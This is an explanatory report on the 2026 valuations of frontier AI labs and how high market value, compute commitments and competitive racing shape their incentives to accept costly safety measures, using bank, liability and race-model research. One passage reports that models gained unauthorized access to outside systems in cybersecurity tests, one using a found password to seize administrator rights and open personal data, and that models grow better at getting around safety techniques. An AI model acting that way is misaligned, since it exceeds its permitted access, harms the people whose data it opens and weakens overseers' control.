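# How Very High Market Values Shape AI Firms' Safety Incentives and Political Power

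## How much are AI firms worth, and what does that number measure?

Frontier labs are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2026 investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars each, a level very few companies have ever reached. These valuations may affect how much a lab will give up for safety when a precaution would reduce its sales or let a rival get ahead. They may also affect how much influence the lab has over the governments that regulate it.

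### What a market value is

A company's market value is the value of the whole company implied by the price investors pay for its shares. For a company listed on a stock exchange, it is the latest share price times the number of shares. For a private company, the same calculation uses the share price from the last funding round.

A share gives its owner a claim on the company's future profits, so its price depends mostly on forecasts of those profits. The simplest textbook formula is V = π / (r − g), where π is next year's profit, r is the yearly return investors demand and g is the yearly rate at which profit will grow forever. If next year's profit is $10 billion and investors demand a 10 percent return, the company is worth $200 billion at 5 percent growth and $333 billion at 7 percent. For a young company that earns little now, nearly all the value comes from profits expected in later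 years, so the value changes as soon as investors revise their forecasts.

The number is also based on the sale of a small part of the company. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, it sold about 1.1 billion of its roughly 18 billion shares to the public, or one in sixteen. The price those buyers paid set the value of the other shares.

A private firm negotiates its valuation with investors. Dina reported in September that investors had offered to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (*OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, 2026). By late October the target had fallen to $1.25 trillion (Dina, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, 2026).

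### The figures in late 2026

Anthropic's listing was the largest ever, passing the record of about $75 billion that SpaceX set in June. The company priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. Anthropic (2026) reported final proceeds of $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Seven technology firms, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price, bringing the total to $119.5 billion.

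At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. The stock opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at $2 trillion, and closed its first day at $97.17, or roughly $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Marketplace. The same report valued SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, at about $1.95 trillion. SpaceX absorbed the AI lab xAI earlier in the year, but only part of its value reflects investors' expectations about AI. Apple was worth $5.1 trillion, Microsoft $3.8 trillion, and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on, $3.6 trillion.

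OpenAI has not gone public and plans to do so in 2027. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported on November 6 that investors had wired the first $11 billion of a round that could grow by another $9 billion. As of early December, $1.25 trillion was still OpenAI's latest valuation.

These numbers can change a great deal within days. Anthropic's shares traded at roughly $82 in late November and above $110 on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Two days later they reached a record $123.18, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). With 18 billion shares, that is a rise of more than $700 billion in nine days, over half of OpenAI's value. Investors' forecasts of Anthropic's profits in the 2030s probably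 did not change by that much. One likely cause is that Anthropic was joining large-company indexes that week, and index funds buy whatever stocks are in an index, at whatever price. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) cited an estimate that such funds would buy up to 30 percent of the offered shares by the end of the year.

Published figures disagree even on a single day. On December 3 the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻, in *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), put Anthropic's market value at $1.57 trillion, at about $119 a share. The French site ABC Bourse, in *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026), put it at nearly $2.2 trillion, at about $122 a share. Dividing value by price gives about 13 billion shares for the first figure and about 18 billion for the second, so the lower figure apparently leaves out some classes of stock. The larger share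 count matches the Associated Press figure for the first day.

### What a price of $1.75 trillion takes for granted

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Four quarters at that pace would total $67.8 billion. Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion was about 26 times that, so investors paid about $26 for each dollar of yearly sales. The same ratio is 25 for OpenAI, with a value of $1.25 trillion and about $50 billion of annualized revenue, and about 12 for Apple, with $416 billion of revenue in its last fiscal year.

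To justify a multiple of 26, Anthropic would have to earn about $83 billion a year in five years, slightly more than Amazon's $77.7 billion. This estimate assumes that shareholders want a return of 10 percent a year, which would require the company to be worth about $2.8 trillion by then. It also assumes that Anthropic will trade at about 34 times its past year's profit, which Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings*, reported in August as the average for companies in the Nasdaq 100 index.

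How much revenue that takes depends on the profit margin. Alphabet keeps about 33 cents of each dollar of revenue as net profit, and Apple keeps 27. If Anthropic kept 30, it would need $276 billion of revenue, four times the present pace, or growth of about 32 percent a year for five years. Its sales grew 47 percent in the third quarter alone, but it does not have a 30 percent margin. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts its adjusted margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, at 15 percent. If Anthropic kept only 15 cents of each dollar, it would need about $550 billion of revenue, more than Apple or Alphabet takes in today, and growth of 52 percent a year. Investors are therefore betting on cheaper computing and firm prices at least as much as on demand. Price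 cuts and discounts already reduced the quarter's revenue growth by about $600 million.

Informed people disagreed about this bet until the last moment. In August some of Anthropic's backers expected a valuation of $2 trillion or more, but by November one shareholder was reportedly suggesting closer to $1 trillion.

### Commitments and cash

A company cannot spend its market value, so cash is a better guide to what it can pay for. Anthropic's obligations are several times larger than its cash. The company had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, including an unused credit line. The listing and the private sale together raised $117.6 billion before fees. Its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of them for computing, total $895.4 billion. That total equals thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter pace.

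The total is less alarming given the payment dates. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September, which the company can cover. About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Contracts that include a right to terminate or have not yet met their starting conditions account for $213.8 billion, but contracts without a fixed price could add another $150 to $175 billion. Payments through 2030 average a little over $100 billion a year, about 50% more than Anthropic's current annualized revenue, so the plan depends on continued revenue growth.

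Some of the contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer owes the money even if it leaves the capacity idle. A lab that held back a model for safety reasons would still owe these payments. OpenAI is in a similar position, with more than $665 billion of chip and data center commitments as of July. Loans fund part of the construction, and Google and Broadcom have agreed to absorb some of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying, as Epoch AI explains in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*.

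### Two kinds of concentration

People who worry that AI firms are "too big" can mean two different things.

Stock market concentration means that a few firms make up much of the value of all shares. Eleven companies in the S&P 500 index have reached a market value of a trillion dollars, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia alone are worth $12.5 trillion together. AI firms' finances are also linked. Amazon reported $62.6 billion of net income for the second quarter of 2026, and its pretax income included $53.4 billion that came primarily from its investments in Anthropic. A fall in Anthropic's valuation would therefore affect Amazon's reported earnings.

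Product market concentration means that a few firms make most of the sales of a product. EconoTimes reported, without naming a source, that Anthropic receives 55 percent of business spending on language models through programming interfaces, nearly twice OpenAI's share. OpenAI leads among consumers.

A firm can have a high market value without much market power, or market power without a high market value. A town's only cement works has a monopoly but is too small to matter to any pension fund. Apple is worth more than any other company, yet most of the world's smartphones run Google's Android. US antitrust law deals with product markets, and no US law limits how much a company may be worth. AI firms currently have very high market values, and how much market power they have is contested. A 55 percent share is large, but OpenAI and Google both sell close substitutes.

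### Standard Oil and AT&T

People looking for a precedent often cite two American companies. Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's oil company, controlled most US refining until the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. AT&T ran nearly the whole US telephone system until it split on January 1, 1984.

Standard Oil had about 983,000 shares, which traded at between $600 and $700 in 1911, so it was worth around $650 million. That was just under 2 percent of a US economy of about $34 billion. AT&T was worth about $60 billion at the end of 1983, or 1.6 percent of a $3.6 trillion economy. The table compares these rough figures with current ones, assuming US output of $32 trillion in 2026.

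| Company | Date | Market value | Share of US yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1911 | $0.65 billion | 1.9% |
| AT&T | end of 1983 | $60 billion | 1.6% |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | 4% |
| Anthropic | November 19, 2026 | $1.75 trillion | 5.5% |
| SpaceX | November 2026 | $1.95 trillion | 6% |
| Apple | November 2026 | $5.1 trillion | 16% |

By this measure OpenAI, the smallest of the modern four, is twice the size of Standard Oil. Consumer prices have risen roughly 35-fold since 1911, which turns Standard Oil's $650 million into about $23 billion, while scaling by the size of the economy gives about $600 billion. Popular lists that put the company at a trillion dollars or more "in today's money" need another method, such as adding up the current values of descendants like ExxonMobil and Chevron, which counts a century of later oil finds, investment and mergers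 as Standard Oil's. The estimates vary so much by method that a figure given without its method is close to meaningless.

Measuring a firm's market value as a share of output is also flawed, because it compares a stock of wealth with a year's flow of production, and share prices have risen much faster than production. In 1983 all listed US shares together were worth about half a year's output, and today they are worth about two years'. AT&T in 1983 and Anthropic on its first day of trading were each worth about 3 percent of the stock market, but AT&T employed about a million people, while Anthropic employs thousands. Market value measures expected profit, which is a poor guide to how many voters, towns or suppliers depend on a firm today.

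### What counts as a costly safety measure

A costly safety measure is a precaution that gives up something the company would otherwise keep. The kinds differ in what the company gives up:

- money, as when a lab pays outside specialists to attack a model before release;
- computing power, as when it runs a second model to watch what the first one does, on chips that could have served customers;
- staff time, as when it moves researchers from building the next model to finding out why the current one misbehaves;
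- a product, as when it keeps a finished model off the market;
- time against rivals, as when it postpones a training run until its security is good enough.

Plenty of safety work requires no sacrifice from the lab. If a test also makes the product sell better, running it doesn't show what the lab would give up for safety.

Time is usually the largest cost because of market value. A firm's delay cost is the share of its market value that it expects to lose by training or releasing a model later. If a delay cost Anthropic 1 percent of its first-day value, the loss would be $17.5 billion, more than a quarter's revenue. By comparison, customers the company had flagged brought in 5 to 7 percent of revenue, according to EconoTimes. Dropping all of them would cost $3 billion to $5 billion a year at the current pace of revenue.

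Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) tells investors this on the cover. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the first version of the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That willingness may soon be tested. The amended filing warned that Anthropic might "imminently" reach the point that its safety policy defines as AI dramatically speeding up progress, which Rijo read as a trigger for extra safety rules.

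A company that finds such measures too expensive can try to change the rules instead. Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Where no rule binds a lab, the public can rely only on the lab's promises. A promise is a credible commitment if others can expect the lab to keep it because breaking it is impossible or would leave the lab worse off than keeping it.

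## Does a very high market value make a firm more careful?

Economic theory gives conflicting answers. Research on banks suggests that a high value encourages caution, because the owners of a valuable firm lose more if it fails. Research on accidents and liability gives reasons for doubt, because a firm cannot lose more than it is worth, however much harm it does, and a more valuable firm gives up more money each time it slows down. Which effect is stronger depends on the kind of precaution and the size of the harm.

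### Franchise value and the evidence from banks

Franchise value is the part of a firm's worth that comes from expected future profits and disappears if the firm fails or loses its licence. Suppose a bank can make a loan that is equally likely to earn $20 million or bankrupt the bank. If the bank fails, government deposit insurance repays the depositors. If the bank has no future profits to protect, its owners gain $10 million on average from making the loan. If its future profits are worth $100 million, the owners also lose $50 million on average, so they turn the loan down.

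By this reasoning, Anthropic's owners should be very careful. The company had about $264 billion in cash and unused credit, including the money from its listing. More than $1.2 trillion of its $1.5 trillion valuation therefore depended mostly on profits it had not yet earned. An accident that led a government to shut the company down, or customers to leave for good, would wipe out that value.

The best-known test of the idea concerns American banks. The US government had insured deposits since the 1930s and charged safe and risky banks the same premium rate, which rewards risk, yet major problems began only in the early 1980s. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) proposed that competition had made bank charters less valuable, so bankers had less to lose and took more risk. In an earlier version, Keeley (1988) found that among 85 large bank holding companies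 from 1970 to 1986, those with a higher market value relative to the book value of their assets held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors with money at stake considered them safer.

The measure is flawed because a bank's market value includes the value of the government guarantee, which grows as the bank takes more risk. Bad loans also lower a bank's market value and count as a sign of risk, so low value and measured risk can appear together even if the owners never chose to gamble. Later studies using similar measures disagreed, and some results depended on which years the researchers picked.

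Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, got around part of the problem with a natural experiment. In 1986 oil prices collapsed and Congress cut tax breaks for property, which wrecked the Texas real estate market and wiped out the profits that thrifts there, which specialize in home mortgages, were earning on their existing loans. Theory predicts that after such a shock, owners with good prospects will take less risk in order to survive, while owners with poor prospects will gamble, since the insurer will bear most of the losses.

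Gan compared 259 Texas thrifts in 1984 with the 233 that remained in 1987. Average direct investment in real estate, a risky use of a thrift's money, rose from 0.96 to 2.28 percent of assets. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the risk ranking grew from 2.55 to 6.40 percentage points. In the rest of the country, the average rose only from 0.24 to 0.33 percent. Thrifts with lower franchise value were more likely to increase their risk, and franchise value was lower in towns with more thrifts. The split did not appear among rural thrifts, which the crash had largely spared, so a nationwide trend is an unlikely explanation.

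However, a higher market value does not always make a firm more careful. *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (Furlong and Kwan, 2005) covers US banks from 1986 to 2003. Franchise value clearly restrained risk in the early years, when it was low on average, but the restraint weakened later, even though average franchise value had risen substantially. Furlong and Kwan thought that stricter capital rules and closer supervision were by then doing much of the restraining instead. Frontier labs face no capital rules of that kind, so the earlier period may be the better guide to them.

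John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò made a more basic objection in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005). Earlier models assumed that banks choose their own level of risk, but borrowers choose much of it. A bank with few competitors charges more for loans. Borrowers who owe more keep less of any success, so they take bigger gambles and default more often. Market power can therefore make a bank both more valuable and more likely to fail. In a 2006 paper with Abu Al Jalal, they used data on about 2,500 US banks and on banks in 134 countries, and found that banks in more concentrated markets were closer to failure. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo replied in 2010 that higher interest on the loans that borrowers repay gives banks a cushion against losses. In their model, as the number of banks grows, the risk of failure first falls and then rises.

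The objection applies only partly to AI. Most of a lab's customers pay for what they use and owe it no debt, so a high price does not push them into gambles in the same way. But customers can still do harm that the lab did not choose, and a lab with more customers faces more of this risk.

### Harm larger than the firm

A failed bank mostly hurts its owners, its creditors and the deposit insurer, but a serious AI accident could hurt people who never dealt with the company and cost them more than the company is worth. A firm cannot pay damages beyond what it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent larger harms. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses this weak incentive. A company that owns $1 million and could cause a $10 million accident will spend on prevention as if the accident cost $1 million.

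Even a trillion-dollar firm could cause an accident that does more harm than the firm is worth. Suppose an accident did $10 trillion of harm, nearly a third of a year's US output. The owners of a firm worth $1.5 trillion would lose at most that amount, because shareholders cannot lose more than the value of their shares. Other people would bear the remaining $8.5 trillion, so the owners would have a financial reason to care about only 15 percent of the harm.

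Victims would collect much less than $1.5 trillion. Expected profits vanish in a disaster, and a court can only divide what is left, such as cash and equipment. Anthropic's $264 billion of cash and credit would cover less than 3 percent of a $10 trillion harm, and its suppliers and lenders would also have claims on that money. A high market value can therefore deter a firm from causing a disaster without providing the money to compensate the victims.

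Insurance is the usual remedy. If a law required labs to insure against all the harm they could cause, insurers would charge careless labs more, and the labs would pay for some of the risk every year instead of only after a disaster. But Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the capacity of any single insurer, or even of the whole industry together, might not be enough to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

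Insurance gaps have already appeared in ordinary cases. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), the prospectus disclosed a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance did not fully cover. Anthropic has also given some indemnities (promises to cover certain losses of other parties) with no upper limit. The settlement equals 0.1% of the company's value at listing, so claims of this size are well within what the firm can pay.

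In the same document, Anthropic warned investors of much larger dangers. It said that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions may decline. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of the company's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

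Warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of how likely a danger is. Companies list every risk they can think of, because investors who were warned have a weaker case in court. The statement about insurers is more informative, because outsiders can check the insurance market.

A prospectus also covers only dangers to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argued that harms appear there only where they might become a cost to Anthropic. Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, keeps a register of 103 AI risks and found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the erosion of workers' skills. The comparison is a little unfair, because the law requires a prospectus to inform investors. But an owner who cares only about returns would choose which harms to prevent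 in the same way.

### What waiting costs

A frontier lab's value depends on its future models, so it cannot protect that value by standing still, as a bank can protect its franchise by refusing risky loans and continuing to serve its old customers. Anthropic acknowledged to investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that the capabilities of those models may outrun its safety measures. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's business will lose to rivals unless it manages to use AI to improve AI. A lab that chooses caution can therefore lose some of the value that gave it a reason to be cautious.

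In an illustrative example, a firm worth $1.5 trillion could delay its next model at a cost of 2 percent of its value, or $30 billion. Nobody has measured the real figures. The delay would cut the chance of an accident that wipes out the firm by half a percentage point, for example from 1.5 percent to 1 percent. That would save the owners half a percent of $1.5 trillion on average, or $7.5 billion. Because this is less than the $30 billion cost, they refuse to delay.

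Now suppose the accident would do $10 trillion of harm in all, including the loss of the firm. Half a percent of that is $50 billion. If the delay costs society the same $30 billion that it costs the firm, society would come out $20 billion ahead, but the firm still turns the delay down.

The firm's size has no effect on its decision. Write V for the firm's market value, d for the delay cost as a share of that value, and c for the cut in the chance of ruin. The owners gain from waiting only if

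c × V > d × V, which simplifies to c > d.

Market value cancels out of the firm's decision because it scales both the cost of delay and the loss from ruin. If delay costs 2 percent of a firm's value, the firm waits only if waiting lowers the chance of ruin by more than 2 percentage points, whether it is worth $20 billion or $5 trillion. Society's threshold is much lower. In the example it is $30 billion divided by $10 trillion, or 0.3 percentage points. Any delay that cuts the risk by between 0.3 and 2 points benefits society but costs the owners money.

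If investors want a yearly return of 10 percent, delaying all of a firm's future profits by just eleven weeks lowers its value by about 2 percent. A shorter delay could lower it as much if customers left for a competitor in the meantime.

If an accident would destroy only half of the firm's value, waiting has to cut the risk by twice as much, or 4 points, to pay off. The cost to society may be less than $30 billion, because rivals would pick up some of the lost sales, or more, because customers would go without a useful model for a while. And if a less careful rival moved ahead during the delay, the total danger would fall by less than half a point. Models of several racing firms include this effect.

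The strongest reply to the example is that the people who run companies care about more than the share price. An accident that endangered everyone would also endanger the owners and their families. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. A delay that removed a tenth of that danger would cut the chance by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, which is close to the 2-point threshold even without counting the harm to outsiders. But Amodei's estimate covers AI from every developer, and one company's short delay would probably remove much less than a tenth of that danger.

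Directors could also give weight to the public's interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company's duties as a public benefit corporation extend to the people its conduct materially affects. In the example, the delay becomes worthwhile if directors count each dollar of harm to outsiders as at least 53 cents of harm to the firm, though the law does not set any such rate.

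### Precautions with a fixed price

Size does help with precautions whose cost does not grow with the firm. Suppose a lab can spend $500 million on better security, which cuts the chance of an accident that would do $200 billion of harm by half a percentage point. A firm worth $1.5 trillion could pay the full damages, so the security saves it $1 billion on average, more than it costs. A firm worth $20 billion could lose only $20 billion, so the security saves it $100 million on average. Its owners would lose money by buying the security, although society would gain.

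| Firm's value | Precaution | Cost to the firm | Total harm from the accident | Firm's average saving | Society's average saving | Does it pay for the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | Delay | $30 billion | $10 trillion | $7.5 billion | $50 billion | No |
| $20 billion | Delay | $0.4 billion | $10 trillion | $0.1 billion | $50 billion | No |
| $1.5 trillion | Security | $0.5 billion | $200 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
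| $20 billion | Security | $0.5 billion | $200 billion | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | No |

The security justifies its cost for any firm worth more than $100 billion. A firm worth $200 billion already expects to pay for the entire harm, so any further rise in value, even to $1.5 trillion, gives its owners no new reason to guard against this particular accident.

A higher market value can even make a firm less willing to wait. If an accident would cause $200 billion in harm, a delay that cost the large firm $30 billion would have to cut the risk by 15 percentage points for the firm to break even. The $20 billion firm would need a cut of only 2 points. The large firm would lose a smaller share of its value in the accident and would give up far more money by waiting.

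High value should make labs more willing to pay for outside testers, security staff and safety research, whose costs are largely fixed. It gives them much less reason to hold back a product or postpone a training run. The incentive to pay for computing power to monitor models in use falls in between, because that cost rises with the number of customers. A high share price also makes it cheaper to raise cash. A company worth $1.5 trillion can fund a $500 million precaution by selling about 0.03 percent of itself. Owners' interests alone should therefore lead a valuable lab to spend heavily on safety, so a large safety budget is little evidence of whether it would accept a delay.

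### Pressure from the share price

A high share price can push managers to protect the price itself, a motive missing from the worked example, where they only compare two losses. *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005), by Michael Jensen, describes how this happens when shares are overvalued, meaning the price is so high that managers could justify it only by luck. Managers who realize this still face punishment if results disappoint, so they try to postpone the disappointment. They buy other companies with their overvalued shares, start projects that look like growth, and cut spending that would pay off only later. Some end up falsifying the accounts. Being paid in shares makes the temptation stronger. The threat of a takeover, which usually restrains bad managers, does not help here, because no buyer can profit by paying too much for a company and then correcting its price.

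Jensen's main example was Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. He thought that Enron had been worth about $30 billion when the market priced it at about $70 billion, and that its managers ruined a viable business by trying to justify the higher price.

Nobody can yet tell whether the AI labs are overvalued, but their prices are justified only if they achieve exceptional results, including years of very fast revenue growth. Investors can react harshly to small disappointments. In early 2005 eBay's shares fell 22 percent after it reported quarterly earnings one cent a share below analysts' forecasts. The same percentage fall for a firm worth $1.5 trillion would be $330 billion, eleven times the delay cost in the worked example. If a delay made a lab miss a forecast, it could cost far more than 2 percent of the lab's value.

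*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) tests whether this pressure affects safety by examining workplace injuries at US companies that exactly met or barely beat analysts' profit forecasts. Earlier research had shown that such companies are unusually likely to have changed their behaviour to meet the forecasts. The sample excluded financial firms and regulated industries. It covered 868 firms and 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces, according to Caskey and Ozel's article *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017, reposted by MEC&F Expert Engineers).

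Injury and illness rates were 5 to 15 percent higher when a firm met or barely beat its forecast. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* puts the difference at about one worker in 24 injured, against one in 27 at other firms, or roughly 46 more injuries per 10,000 workers. The rates were higher than both at firms that missed their forecasts and at firms that beat them comfortably. Ordinary financial trouble therefore does not explain the pattern well, since the firms that missed should have been in more trouble.

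As injuries rose, employees also produced more, which suggests a faster pace or longer hours, and companies cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight. Caskey and Ozel also found the link weaker where injuries had worse consequences for managers. Their summary for Columbia Law School's blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), gives the examples of strong unions, insurance premiums that rise with injury claims, and government contracts, which a firm with a poor safety record can lose.

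The study is observational, so something else might cause both the near-miss profits and the injuries. A factory rushing to meet a surge of orders could show both. But the link is weaker where injuries are expensive, which supports the study's interpretation, because a surge of orders would hurt workers there too. Applying the result to AI requires more caution, because managers soon learn what everyday injuries cost, while a catastrophic AI accident may never have happened before. If managers neglect frequent harms under pressure, they will probably neglect rare ones at least as much, but the study does not test that.

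Stock market attention can also improve safety. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found fewer injuries at companies with more analysts following them. These companies invested more in safety, were more likely to include safety clauses in their chief executives' pay contracts and talked about safety more often on earnings calls. The published version (2021) reports a stronger link at firms with weak internal governance, where outside scrutiny adds more.

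The two results are compatible. A profit target set by analysts gives managers a reason to cut corners, but questions from analysts about injuries give them a reason not to. A listed lab will get both kinds of attention. However, analysts can question a company about injuries partly because US employers record them in a standard form, so outsiders can compare firms. AI labs report revenue every quarter under common accounting rules, but they publish accounts of their models' misbehaviour in whatever form they choose. Until safety records are as easy to compare, analysts will find it much easier to punish a lab for slow growth than for carelessness.

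## How does rivalry among a few very valuable firms affect safety?

In the example of a single firm weighing a delay, waiting cost 2 percent of the firm's value. The actual cost depends on what other labs do. If every lab stops for a month, each one's profits arrive a month late, but no lab falls behind the others. A lab that stops alone also gets its profits late, and it may lose customers permanently.

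### The cost of waiting alone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026) uses a model that separates these losses. (Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, did not write the Texas thrift study.) In the model, three labs start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race to build AI that outperforms human experts in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe that destroys all three labs. Half of the labs' combined value goes to a single winner, and a lab that finishes a year before a rival is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win it.

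Investors in the model want a return of 3 percent a year, so a month's delay by all three labs costs each of them 0.25 percent of its value. A lab that delays alone loses 2.75 percent, because its odds of winning the prize also get worse, which costs it another 2.5 percent. For a firm worth $1.5 trillion, a month's delay costs $41 billion if it delays alone and about $4 billion if all three labs delay.

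Waiting alone also does less good, because it reduces only the danger from the lab's own models, which is a third of the total. A lab will wait a month on its own only if the same delay by all three labs would raise their chance of survival by more than 8 percent of its current level. Under a rule that binds all three, a gain of 0.25 percent is enough.

| Case in Gan's model | Months to reach top-expert AI | Chance of catastrophe |
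|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 28 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs, head start counts half as much | 29 | 49% |
| Three labs, speed has no effect on who wins | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs at one common pace | 69 | 6% |

These percentages rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set how much a head start matters so that the labs would race at an assumed speed. If the starting figure is 25 percent instead, the lone lab's threshold drops to 1.7 percent, which is still seven times what a common rule requires. The model also assumes that safety researchers make good use of extra time. If they learned nothing from it, the labs would gain nothing by slowing down, together or alone.

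### The original race model

The formal argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that the journal *AI & Society* published as a paper in 2016. *Racing to the Precipice* models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

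A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity, or hostility, between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, but considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e, since winning only helps if the AI works. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail. The gain and the loss balance at

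s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and five teams choose s = 0.2. The table applies the paper's formulas to other cases, all with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
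| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more hostility both raise the chance of disaster, with one exception. Extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' positions. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its own precautions. When every team knows all the positions, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by dropping its precautions to overtake it.

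Doubling every payoff in these formulas leaves each team's choice unchanged, just as market value cancelled out of the single firm's decision. The payoffs matter only through e, which for a company is roughly the share of its value that it would lose if a rival won. A lab that would be worth $1.5 trillion as the winner and $1 trillion as the runner-up has an e of one third. In a market where the winner takes everything, e is 1.

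The model describes a single race with one finish line, whereas real labs release new systems every few months. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a continuing race. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a full pause to the maximum, and a disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is beyond a safety threshold. According to Li Gan's summary, low risk keeps firms racing forever, high risk rules that out, and hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slow pace. The last result reverses the earlier finding about information, probably because a firm in a continuing race can slow down on condition that its rival does too, which requires seeing the rival's capabilities.

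*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also offers some evidence from human players. In its two-player game, which lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round, falling behind drove players to develop unsafely. Volunteers in a game may not behave as company boards do, but the result is a reason to worry about the labs in third and fourth place as much as the leader.

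### Rivalry over ordinary mistakes

Race models deal with catastrophes. Competition may work differently for everyday failures, such as a chatbot giving a customer wrong legal advice, because customers notice those and can leave. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled this kind of failure in a market where one upstream provider supplies a language model to several competing downstream firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service.

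The provider first decides how much safety training data to collect. Each firm then bargains with the provider over an access fee, decides how much safety data to add, and finally decides how much to sell. Accidents cost the firms money through lost reputation or fines. They cost the provider nothing directly, but the provider can charge more for a safer model because it is worth more to the firms.

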